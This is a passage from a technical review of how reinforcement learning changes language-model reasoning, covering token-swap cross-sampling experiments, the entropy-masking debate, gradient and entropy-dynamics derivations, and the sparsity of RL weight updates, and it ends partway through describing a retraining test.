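Finding divergent positions doesn't show that they matter for accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* tests this by cross-sampling, in which one model writes most of a response and another supplies the tokens at selected positions. The switching rule is

$$S_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\, JS\big(\pi_{\text{main}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{other}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) > \varepsilon \,\big],$$

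where $\varepsilon$ is the divergence threshold. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It gives both models the text so far and computes the divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, it draws the next token from the other model and adds one to a count of interventions. Otherwise it draws from the main model.
3. It appends the token and starts again, until the response ends or reaches the limit of 8,000 tokens.

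In forward cross-sampling, the base model is the main model, and the trained model supplies the tokens at divergent positions. Reverse cross-sampling switches their roles. An intervention budget $k$ limits the number of interventions, after which the main model finishes the response alone. Raising $k$ step by step shows how accuracy changes as more tokens come from the other model.

A draw from the other model often gives the same token the main model would have written. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the program drew from the trained model about 75 times per response, but only 38 of those draws changed the token. The table counts only these effective substitutions. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

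| Test | Training | Direction | Threshold | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | forward | 0.03 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23 | above 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reverse | 0.05 | 29 | 5% | 25.52 | below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | forward | 0.08 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23 | above 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reverse | 0.06 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 | below 8.5 |
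| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | forward | 0.05 | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3 | above 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reverse | 0.05 | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71 | below 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | forward | 0.1 | 230 | 6.47% | 5 | above 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reverse | 0.08 | 181 | 9.89% | 32 | below 4.5 |

On AIME 2024, 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model triple the base model's accuracy, and 29 tokens from the base model undo the SimpleRL model's gain. The base model's replacements are mostly plausible in context, and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the tokens they replace, yet the answers that follow are wrong much more often.

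DAPO needs about seven times as many substitutions as SimpleRL on AIME 2024, for a gain about twice as large. Much of the difference comes from response length. The figures imply roughly 3,600 tokens per response for DAPO and 1,000 for SimpleRL, so the share of changed tokens only doubles. Still, 280 changed tokens is a lot to call a few critical decisions. The thresholds also differ from row to row, and for Mistral-Small-24B the team lowered the forward threshold to 0.002. Each count shows how many substitutions were enough under one threshold, so small differences between rows mean little.

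On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens taken from the SimpleRL model scored a little over one point higher than the SimpleRL model. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but the gap is less than half of one AIME problem.

Some threshold had to recover the trained model's accuracy, because when $\varepsilon$ is zero the program consults the trained model wherever the two distributions differ at all, and the result is exactly what the trained model would write. In the experiment, the accuracy returned at thresholds well above zero. *Sparse but Critical* also proves that if the switching rule uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, the divergence between the mixed responses and the other model's responses is at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of positions left alone. With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 such positions, that bound permits a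 divergence of 28, which rules out almost nothing, so the evidence that so few tokens are enough comes from the experiment.

### Controls and a repeat on other models

The choice of positions matters. When the Qwen team replaced tokens at random positions with tokens sampled from the DAPO model, accuracy rose much more slowly with the number of replacements than it did when the positions were selected.

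Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a version of the experiment with greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable token. Wherever the two models' first choices differed, they used the trained model's. This guaranteed the trained model's answer word for word, so the exact match in accuracy on all four pairs of models is uninformative. The useful finding is that the first choices differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions.

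The control inserted a random token from the base model's top 20 at those positions, and it did no better than the base model. This shows that the particular token matters, but the control is easy to beat because the fifteenth most likely token is often nonsense.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, independently repeated the experiment with a harder control. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their decoder uses the trained model's first choice at the roughly 4 percent of positions where the two models' first choices differ, and samples from the base model everywhere else. The table shows the contributions of the opening word and the later tokens separately.

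| What writes the response | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 |
| The same opening, then the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.74 |
| Base model with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models differ | 18.44 |
| Trained model alone | 19.32 |

The decoder recovers 90.5 percent of the gain, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 109. Part of the benefit could come from taking the top choice at a difficult point instead of sampling. The third row makes the test stronger by controlling for this. Taking the base model's own top choices adds only 1.5 points to the opening, and the trained model's choices add another 3.7.

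The trained model usually starts with "Alright, I have this problem", and all 1,920 of the decoder's responses began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that one word, and changing nothing else, recovers 35 percent of the gain in accuracy.

The researchers repeated the swap on MATH500 with two more pairs of models. Their figures imply that the swap recovered about 89 percent of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 87 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, so the result isn't confined to Qwen.

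### What changes at a divergent position

Most of the change is a reordering of candidate tokens. The Qwen team looked at positions where the divergence between the two models was above 0.1. At these positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 percent under SimpleRL. At about 30 percent of these positions, the two models had the same first choice and differed only in how much probability they gave the candidates.

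Akgül and colleagues did the reverse, running the trained models over answers that the base models wrote to MATH500 problems, and found much the same. Where the two models' first choices differed, the trained model's choice had an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4 in the base model. Their text reports no choices outside the base model's top five, but their table shows such choices at between 0.01 and 0.12 percent of all positions. For the model trained with PPO, these make up about 3 percent of the positions where the first choice changed.

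Tokens that the base model would hardly ever have written are a small share of those at divergent positions, but one long response may contain several. Under DAPO, about 5 percent of the trained model's first choices at divergent positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Cross-sampling with a threshold of 0.1 drew from the DAPO model about 326 times per response on AIME 2025. If the same share holds there, each response contained about 16 such tokens. *Sparse but Critical* didn't test these tokens separately, but it notes that they are more common in the stronger model and may contribute to its better reasoning. The claim that training only selects among existing options is therefore weaker for DAPO than for SimpleRL.

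*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by Chen, Li and Zou, connects the reordering to the model's choice of overall approach. They also found, using rank shifts, that training modifies a sparse subset of tokens, and they developed a theory in which training selects among reasoning patterns. They sorted responses by the pattern each one followed, such as splitting a domain into intervals. They then gave the model the beginning of a base-model response that was already following a pattern. Fixing the pattern let them separate changes in how often the model picks it from changes in how well the model carries it out. On this account, a reordering at one position matters because it changes which method the response follows.

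### Adding the direction of change

Divergence gives the size of a difference without its direction. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from the Qwen Pilot Team, proposes a signed measure for each token that appears in a text:

$$\Delta \log p(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This score is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely. In the earlier example, where training changes the two tokens' probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the first token scores −2.2 and the second +2.2, but the divergence is the same whichever token the model writes.

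The team tested the measure by replacing tokens. The base model draws a token, and if its signed difference falls below a threshold, the program draws again from the trained model. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, this replaces the first token but keeps the second, because training favors it. On AIME 2024, replacing about 10 percent of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy across three pairs of models. Selecting tokens by Kullback-Leibler divergence took clearly more replacements, and selecting them by entropy took more still. Part of this difference may come from how replacements are counted, because a rule based on divergence also replaces tokens that training favors, which adds to the count but changes the text little.

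More interesting is what happens when the program goes further than the trained model did. The team extended the change in the same direction with

$$\log \pi_{\text{extra}} = (1 + \gamma) \log \pi_{\text{trained}} - \gamma \log \pi_{\text{base}} + \text{constant}.$$

Applying $\gamma = 0.1$ at 5.2 percent of positions raised the DAPO-trained 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.50 to 55.31. Applying it at 20 percent of positions gave 55.10, so the extra positions added nothing. The gain is small for a 30-problem test, but it suggests that the signed difference at those few positions points toward better answers.

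The same team also tried to connect the marker to training. Tokens with the largest positive differences had low probabilities in both models, and training pushes low-probability tokens hardest because the push scales with $1 - p$. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rollouts that excluded the least likely tokens, even a mild filter (top-p of 0.95) lowered accuracy substantially. This suggests that rare tokens matter during training, though the filter also reduces the variety of solutions the model tries.

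A second training experiment is less clear. It isn't strong evidence for either of two opposite schemes, because both beat ordinary training by a point or so. Ordinary training gave the 7B model an average of 42.12 over three tests. Giving low-probability tokens extra weight in the update raised the average to 43.75, and an existing method that gives extra weight to high-probability tokens raised it to 43.11.

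### What token swaps leave open

The program in these experiments runs the trained model at every step, so the results don't show that the base model could already solve the problems with only a little help. In the first-choice version, the base model writes 96 percent of the tokens only because the trained model has the same first choice at those positions. The trained model determines where to intervene and what to write there, so the base model can't reproduce the result alone. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the later interventions with fixed rules, such as inserting "Wait" at certain points, but did not get the same benefit.

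Training may also have changed the positions that the swap leaves alone, in ways that accuracy on one attempt doesn't reveal. Given 256 attempts per problem, the mixed decoder solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems at least once, while the trained model solved 61.4 percent. This is probably because training also concentrated probability on the first choice at positions where the two models agree. The decoder samples from the base model there, so it keeps more of the base model's variety.

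A small number of swaps can also greatly change the rest of the text, because the base model continues from each borrowed token. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The figure of four percent of positions includes only the swapped tokens. It leaves out the thousands of later tokens that differ as a result, which may make up most of the response.

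This sensitivity isn't specific to reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) used a reasoning model with 8 billion weights to choose about 8 percent of the tokens for Qwen3-0.6B, a base model less than a tenth of its size. The small model recovered most of the large one's reasoning ability and outperformed its own post-trained version. The large model wasn't trained from the small one, so successful swapping shows that a few choices can determine the course of an answer, but it can't by itself show that training made a small change.

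The intervention budget doesn't identify which choices those are. Accuracy rises steadily as the budget grows, without a sudden jump, and *Sparse but Critical* concludes that each intervention helps on average. But the curve averages over many responses, so it would look equally smooth if every substitution helped a little or if each response depended on one or two tokens whose positions varied between responses. Telling these cases apart would require swapping single tokens within the same response and finishing it many times, as in the estimates of credit for reward.

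The main limitation of cross-sampling is that it shows where the models differ but not what in training caused the difference, because it uses no training rollouts. For example, rollouts that began with "Alright" may have succeeded more often, so that the gradients at the first position made the word more common. Or updates at later tokens, in the long and careful solutions that tend to follow that opening, may have raised its probability through the shared weights. Either process could produce the same two models, and swapping their tokens would then give the same result. One way to distinguish the two would be to train again without the gradient at the first position and see whether the model still learns to say "Alright".

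## Whether entropy is the cause or only a marker

The view that high-entropy tokens account for most of the effect of training includes the claim that uncertainty itself makes a token useful to train on. But uncertain positions also tend to have larger gradients, and more can depend on the choice made there, so entropy might be only a marker for one of these other properties. This matters for tracing behavior because a marker that works for Qwen models on mathematics may fail on tasks where entropy is not correlated with that property.

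### How strongly each choice pushes the model

Gradient size follows directly from how a model turns raw scores into probabilities. Write $z_j$ for the raw score, or logit, of token $j$, so that $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The log-probability of the sampled token $y$ is then $z_y - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Differentiating this with respect to every logit gives

$$\nabla_z \log p_y = e_y - p,$$

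where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 at the sampled token and 0 everywhere else, and $p$ is the vector of probabilities. The advantage multiplies this difference. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's score and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability.

The squared length of the vector measures how hard one sampled token pushes:

$$\|e_y - p\|^2 = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_j p_j^2.$$

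The average of $p_y$ over the tokens the model might sample is $\sum_j p_j^2$, so the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,\|e_y - p\|^2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

This is $C$ from the discussion of forking value, the probability that two draws at the position give different tokens. Positions where the model is unsure therefore have larger gradients on average, whether or not the choice there affects the reward.

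| Probabilities | Token sampled | Squared length | Average at the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | either | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the likely one | 0.0002 | 0.0198 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the unlikely one | 1.96 | 0.0198 |

The average squared length of the push is about 25 times as large for the even choice as for the near-certain one. But when the model samples the 1 percent token, the squared length is 1.96, nearly four times that of the even choice. A hundred draws at near-certain positions typically give 99 pushes of length 0.014 in one direction and one push of length 1.4 in the opposite direction. These cancel if every draw has the same advantage. In a single batch they may not cancel, for example if the unlikely token appears in the only correct rollout.

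Entropy and gradient size rank positions slightly differently. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others. The entropy is about 1.02, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, but the expected squared length of the gradient is only 0.19, compared with 0.5. Selecting positions by entropy would therefore favor the first position, even though the model writes the same token there 90% of the time.

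### Rare tokens can dominate an update

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that unlikely tokens distort training. They prove that the length of one token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The multiples depend on how much the later layers stretch or shrink a signal, so they could be far apart in a deep network. The measurements are more convincing, because the length of the gradient over all weights was roughly proportional to $1 - p$ in a 7B Qwen model.

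Those measurements used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie, others always tell the truth, and the model must work out who is who. The researchers took a plain gradient step using only tokens with probability below 0.25, and a separate one using only tokens with probability above 0.75. The step on the unlikely tokens changed the model's probabilities in nearly the same pattern as a step on all tokens. It also changed the likely tokens' probabilities more than the step on the likely tokens did. So a prediction can change a lot at a position whose own gradient was left out of the update.

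An ordinary step often moved likely tokens in the wrong direction. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token at 0.01 keeps about 70 percent of its advantage and a near-certain one keeps nearly all of it. The second, Lopti, updates the model on tokens below 0.5 first and on the rest afterwards. On the puzzles, the first remedy improved GRPO's performance for a 3B model by 35.9 percent, the second by 38.5 percent, and the two together by 46.2 percent.

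The gains in mathematics were about a point. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.98 after ordinary GRPO, 40.01 with reweighting and 39.59 with Lopti on one training set, and 39.83, 41.09 and 40.66 on another. Reweighting also needed a different $\alpha$ for each subject, and a poor value could make it worse than ordinary GRPO.

In one of their control experiments, masking out high-probability tokens in ordinary GRPO significantly lowered performance on the puzzles. This suggests that confident tokens matter, which seems to contradict the entropy view. A defender of that view could reply that masking by probability differs from masking by entropy. For example, if the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is just above the 0.672 cutoff. An entropy mask keeps the update whichever token is sampled, but a probability cutoff of, say, 0.5 would keep it only for the less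 likely token. When the choice doesn't affect the reward, the updates for the two tokens would then no longer cancel, which could harm training even if there were nothing to gain from training on confident positions.

This work also suggests another explanation, that the entropy mask may succeed because it removes the occasional large update from an unlikely token at an otherwise near-certain position. Wang and colleagues report that dropping the low-entropy tokens made training of the 32B model more stable, as expected if those updates were mostly noise. The benefit could then come mostly from less noisy updates and only a little from exploration.

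The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from their strongest experiment, in which training on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy performed badly. At a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the unlikely token accounts for 99 percent of the expected squared length of the gradient. The updates in that run may therefore have been mostly noise from rare tokens. The poor result shows that low-entropy positions can't support training alone, but not that they contribute nothing when the other positions are included.

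### What makes entropy rise or fall

Entropy also changes as a result of training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that without countermeasures it drops sharply early on and performance then levels off. They fitted the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is the model's average entropy and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. This doesn't contradict the finding that the better masked runs had higher entropy, because the formula describes progress within a run and the masking experiment compares different runs.

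To see what drives the fall, suppose an update changes the logits at one position by small amounts $\Delta z_j$. Each probability changes by $p_j$ times the difference between $\Delta z_j$ and the average change. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{j \sim p}\big(\log p_j,\ \Delta z_j\big).$$

Under the natural policy gradient, an idealized form of the update, $\Delta z_j$ is a step size $\eta$ times the token's advantage, so

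$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}\big(\log p,\ A\big).$$

Entropy falls when the model's likely choices are also the ones with high advantages, and rises when unlikely choices do better. *No Free Lunch* (2025) applies the formula to training without a checker, where the reward is the model's own average log-probability. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then positive by construction, so every update lowers the entropy.

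For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the covariance is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the difference in advantage. If the likelier token's advantage is higher by 1, the covariance is zero at 0.5 against 0.5, 0.20 at 0.9 against 0.1, and 0.05 at 0.99 against 0.01. Entropy therefore falls fastest when one token is already much likelier than the other but not nearly certain. When the two are equally likely, entropy does not fall at first, although the gradient is large.

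Cui and colleagues use this result to decide which updates to restrain. Clip-Cov blocks the update at selected tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov penalizes the model for changing its predictions at the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a KL-Cov setting that penalizes only 0.02 percent of tokens. If so few tokens can control the fall in entropy, then training can keep the model exploring without masking four fifths of its text.

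These are likely to be low-probability tokens in wrong rollouts rather than confident ones. A token's contribution to the covariance is its log-probability's deviation from the batch average multiplied by its advantage's deviation. Suppose those averages are −0.3 and 0. In the earlier group of four rollouts, a token with probability 0.999 in the correct rollout contributes about 0.5, while one with probability 0.001 in a wrong rollout contributes about 3.8. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, describes a run that applied Clip-Cov only to values between 1 and 5. By this arithmetic, the clipping mainly stopped training from suppressing unlikely tokens in wrong rollouts.

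The evidence for the theory is mixed. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured entropy change exactly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated the comparison under several settings and found that both quantities fluctuated, with generally small rank correlations between them. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practical training uses a different optimizer. The covariance formula may therefore describe the direction of a simple update correctly but predict real training poorly.

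Results from the methods are mixed as well. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7B model and 6.4 percent for a 32B model. In *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell slowly under Clip-Cov, from 0.73 to 0.64. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which compared several methods at 3B and 7B, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 in a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and few included a final boxed result.

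In that comparison, a method's average entropy also had no consistent relation to its accuracy. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model solved 71.0 percent of MATH500. DAPO had the highest score at that size, 77.2 percent. Average entropy is therefore weak evidence that the mask works by encouraging exploration.

Supporters of the entropy account can reply that where a model is uncertain matters more than how uncertain it is overall. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) supports this. It adds a term to the advantage that strengthens updates at high-entropy tokens and shrinks as the model becomes confident there. It reports more stable training and better reasoning than with a standard reward for uncertainty at every position. However, uncertain positions also have the largest gradients on average, so the result doesn't separate the effect of entropy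 from that of gradient size.

### Confident predictions that training overturned

*Sparse but Critical* tested whether the base and trained models disagree only where the base model was uncertain, as one might expect if training acted only through uncertain positions. It divided positions at a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.1 between the two models and measured the base model's entropy on each side. Low-divergence positions mostly had low entropy, but a noticeable share were uncertain positions that training had left nearly unchanged. With SimpleRL, the base model had been uncertain at most high-divergence positions, but with DAPO these positions covered a wide range of entropies and included some where the base model had been confident.

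DAPO's higher clipping limit explains at least part of this. In the 7B models trained with a limit of 0.28, a larger share of the divergent positions had low base entropy than in those trained with 0.2. The higher limit makes it easier to overturn a confident prediction within the same training run. As a rough calculation, if clipping were a hard cap on growth per batch of rollouts, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches with a limit of 0.2 and at least 16 with 0.28.

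Changes can also concentrate at uncertain positions without reinforcement learning. In the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the divergent positions were concentrated at high base entropy more strongly than in the DAPO model. *Sparse but Critical* notes that this may partly reflect the text, since the base model is less certain on solutions written in another model's style. Still, one can't infer that reward drove a change just because it occurred where the base model was uncertain.

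The best defense of the entropy view is that these comparisons show where predictions changed, but not which training updates changed them. The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that updates at some tokens can strongly move predictions at others, so gradients from uncertain positions could have overturned the confident predictions. Also, the entropy mask uses the current model's uncertainty, while the comparisons use the base model's. If the probabilities of two tokens gradually change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99, they must pass through an even split, at which point the mask would include that position.

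If updates at uncertain positions can change confident predictions elsewhere, as this defense assumes, a high-entropy token's position does not show which behavior its gradient affected. One could test whether these updates are enough by training one model with the entropy mask and one without, then comparing how many of the base model's confident predictions each overturns. If the numbers were similar, updates at uncertain positions would be enough to explain these changes. If the masked model overturned far fewer, the tokens discarded by the mask would have contributed to them.

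### Opposite weightings with similar results

*Sparse but Critical* also tried to use divergence during training. The team multiplied each token's advantage by a weight that depends on how far its probability had moved since the model wrote the rollout. With $r_t$ for the importance ratio, the estimated divergence and the weight are

$$d_t = r_t - \log r_t - 1, \qquad w_t = 1 + s\Big(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha d_t}} - \frac{1}{2}\Big).$$

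The team set $s = 0.3$. The "high-KL boost" favors tokens that have moved more, by raising $\alpha$ from 0 toward 50 starting at step 100. The "low-KL boost" favors tokens that have moved less, by lowering $\alpha$ from 0 toward −50 starting at step 150. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
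| Ordinary DAPO | 33.61 | 18.75 | 75.08 | 42.48 ± 1.35 |
| Low-KL boost | 35.90 | 19.90 | 78.97 | 44.92 ± 0.05 |
| High-KL boost | 36.74 | 20.00 | 78.40 | 45.05 ± 0.79 |

Both weightings beat ordinary DAPO by about two and a half points, and they differ by only 0.13 points. The study concludes that weighting updates by divergence can amplify gains and that a minority of tokens accounts for a disproportionate share of the improvement. The first conclusion is reasonable, though each setting had only three runs. The second doesn't follow, because favoring the opposite tokens worked about as well.

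The interventions were also milder than their names suggest. Since $d_t$ can't be negative, the high-KL weight lies between 1 and 1.15 and the low-KL weight between 0.85 and 1. The low-KL version therefore only weakens updates at tokens whose probabilities have already changed. For a token whose probability has risen by 20 percent, the high-KL weight is about 1.06 and the low-KL weight about 0.94, even after $\alpha$ reaches its final value. At the first gradient step on a batch, no probabilities have changed yet, so every weight is 1.

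The experiment doesn't directly test whether divergence from the *base* model marks the important positions either. It measures movement since the latest rollouts, which can be small at a position that has changed greatly over the whole run. The two versions also began at different steps, so they are not exact opposites.

The same thing happened with the Qwen team's opposite weightings of low- and high-probability tokens. A likely explanation is an effect that opposite rules share, such as a change in step size or more careful tuning than the baseline received.

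The evidence for the entropy mask arguably doesn't have this weakness, because training on the top fifth of tokens by entropy gave very different results from training on the bottom four fifths. Removing tokens entirely is also a much stronger intervention than using a weight that varies by at most 15 percent.

### What else the mask changes

The masking experiment by Wang and colleagues has no control run that keeps a random 20 percent of tokens, and the paper's appendices only illustrate token entropy in sample answers. Jin and colleagues later ran that control.

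The mask also makes the gradient smaller, because the masked objective sums over a fifth of the tokens but still divides by the number of all tokens. This probably matters little with AdamW, the optimizer that *Sparse but Critical* used with the same DAPO recipe. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient size, so a constant factor largely cancels out.

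Results from random masks are hard to interpret because the masks make the update both noisier and smaller. If tokens contribute independently, keeping a random fifth of them makes the update about 2.2 times as noisy relative to its average direction. The random fifth also retains 20 percent of the total gradient, while the highest-entropy fifth retains roughly 60 to 70 percent by the earlier calculation for Qwen3-8B. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the random fifth may have done worse because it kept the wrong tokens or because it kept much less of the gradient.

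Their run with a random 80 percent of tokens partly addresses this. It should have kept more of the total gradient than the entropy mask did, yet it scored about four points lower on AIME 2024, which favors entropy over gradient size alone as the explanation. But it also scored lower than training on all tokens, and an update only about 12 percent noisier is unlikely to explain that gap. Something other than token selection may therefore have lowered the random runs' scores.

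The results from Wang and colleagues are also evidence against the suggestion that longer answers explain the gain. On AIME 2025, the mask made the 32B model's answers 31 percent longer and raised its score by 11.04 points. The 14B model's answers became 71 percent longer and its score rose by 4.79 points, while the 8B model's answers became 37 percent longer and its score rose by only 0.83. If length were the main cause, the gains should follow the increases in length more closely. However, larger models may use extra tokens better, so length could still account for part of the gain.

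Overall, the evidence favors treating entropy as a useful marker. It identifies positions with large average gradients and leaves out many where the choice could hardly matter, but no experiment so far isolates uncertainty itself as the reason training there works. A direct test would take positions with the same entropy and expected gradient size, then split them by how much the choice changes the chance of a correct answer. If training on either half worked equally well, that would support uncertainty as the cause. If the model improved only when trained on the half where the choice matters more, entropy would be only a marker that finds consequential choices with little computation.

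## The view that training changes a small and recurring set of weights

All of a model's predictions come from the same weights, so researchers can also look for the effect of training in those weights instead of in the text. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that most weights had not changed. They also make the stronger claim that the changed weights form a subnetwork. Training only these weights gives nearly the same model, and much of the set recurs when the data or the algorithm changes. If they are right, a learned behavior might have a definite location inside the model.

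### Counting the weights that changed

Write $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ for a model's $n$ weights before and after training. Update sparsity is the share that stayed the same,

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. The table gives the percentage of unchanged weights at this tolerance and at a much stricter one.

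| Released model | Method | Learns from its own rollouts | Unchanged (0.00001) | Unchanged (0.00000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | yes | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0 | not reported |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | yes | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | no | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | no | 95.2 | 87.6 |
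| Eurus 7B | KTO | no | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Mistral ORPO beta 7B | ORPO | no | 76.9 | 73.2 |

PRIME is a policy-gradient method that adds rewards for intermediate steps. DPO (direct preference optimization), KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of answers marked as better or worse, without sampling rollouts. Mukherjee and colleagues count these three methods as reinforcement learning. In their main comparison of ten models, training left 68.5 to 96.0 percent of weights unchanged. The highest figures come from the preference methods, while the four models trained by policy gradient range from 68.5 to 86.0 percent.

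In the most striking case, 86.0 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 steps of training directly from the base model. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged in the models examined.

The upper end of the range depends on the tolerance, because about 24 percent of the weights in Eurus 7B changed by less than 0.00001 and count as unchanged in only one of the two columns. One model in the appendix, Mistral ORPO alpha, falls below the quoted range, with 53.2 percent of its weights unchanged at the usual tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that bf16 rounding hides many small changes, but it also finds far sparser updates after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

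The changed weights are spread over nearly all of the model's matrices, and most layers have a similar share of them. The layer normalization weights, a small group that rescales signals between layers, hardly change. Training only a few layers would therefore leave out many of the weights that ordinary training changes.

### How an update can be sparse and full-rank

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of each matrix's update, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. The average was over 99 percent of the maximum in all four models they tested. This may seem to conflict with sparsity, but the two properties are separate. Compare two updates to a matrix with four rows and four columns:

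$$S = 0.001 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = 0.001 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 6 & 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update $S$ changes 4 of the 16 weights, so its sparsity is 75 percent. Each row responds to a different input, so $S$ has the full rank of four. The update $L$ changes all 16 weights, but every row is a multiple of the first and responds to the same combination of inputs, so $L$ has rank one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to save memory in training, restricts updates to a low-rank form like $L$. The released models' updates look more like $S$.

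However, full rank is weak evidence about what training requires. If training changes a fifth of the weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, each row has about 800 changes, and scattered changes of that kind almost always produce a full-rank update. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds that updates from supervised fine-tuning are also numerically full-rank.

Rank also counts a tiny direction as much as a large one. Yu and colleagues therefore use the stable rank, which divides an update's total squared size by the squared size of its largest direction. $S$ has a rank of four but a stable rank of only $(4 + 1 + 1 + 9)/9 \approx 1.7$. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with GRPO, the median stable rank was 16, compared with 46 after supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model.

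The largest directions of an update can matter much more than the rest. Yu and colleagues tested this on a model trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They kept only the largest 1 percent of directions in each matrix's update and scaled them up to the update's original size. The model kept all of its gains on AIME 2024 and 2025. The same operation on a model trained by supervised fine-tuning reduced its scores below 2 percent.

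### Retraining only the changed weights

The strongest evidence for a subnetwork is a retraining test, which works as follows:

1. Train the model normally and save its final weights, $\theta_{\text{full}}$.
2. Make a mask $m$ that is 1 for every weight that changed and 0 for the rest.
3. Return to the starting weights and train again with the same data, settings and number of steps. At each step, multiply the gradient by $m$ so that only the marked weights can change.
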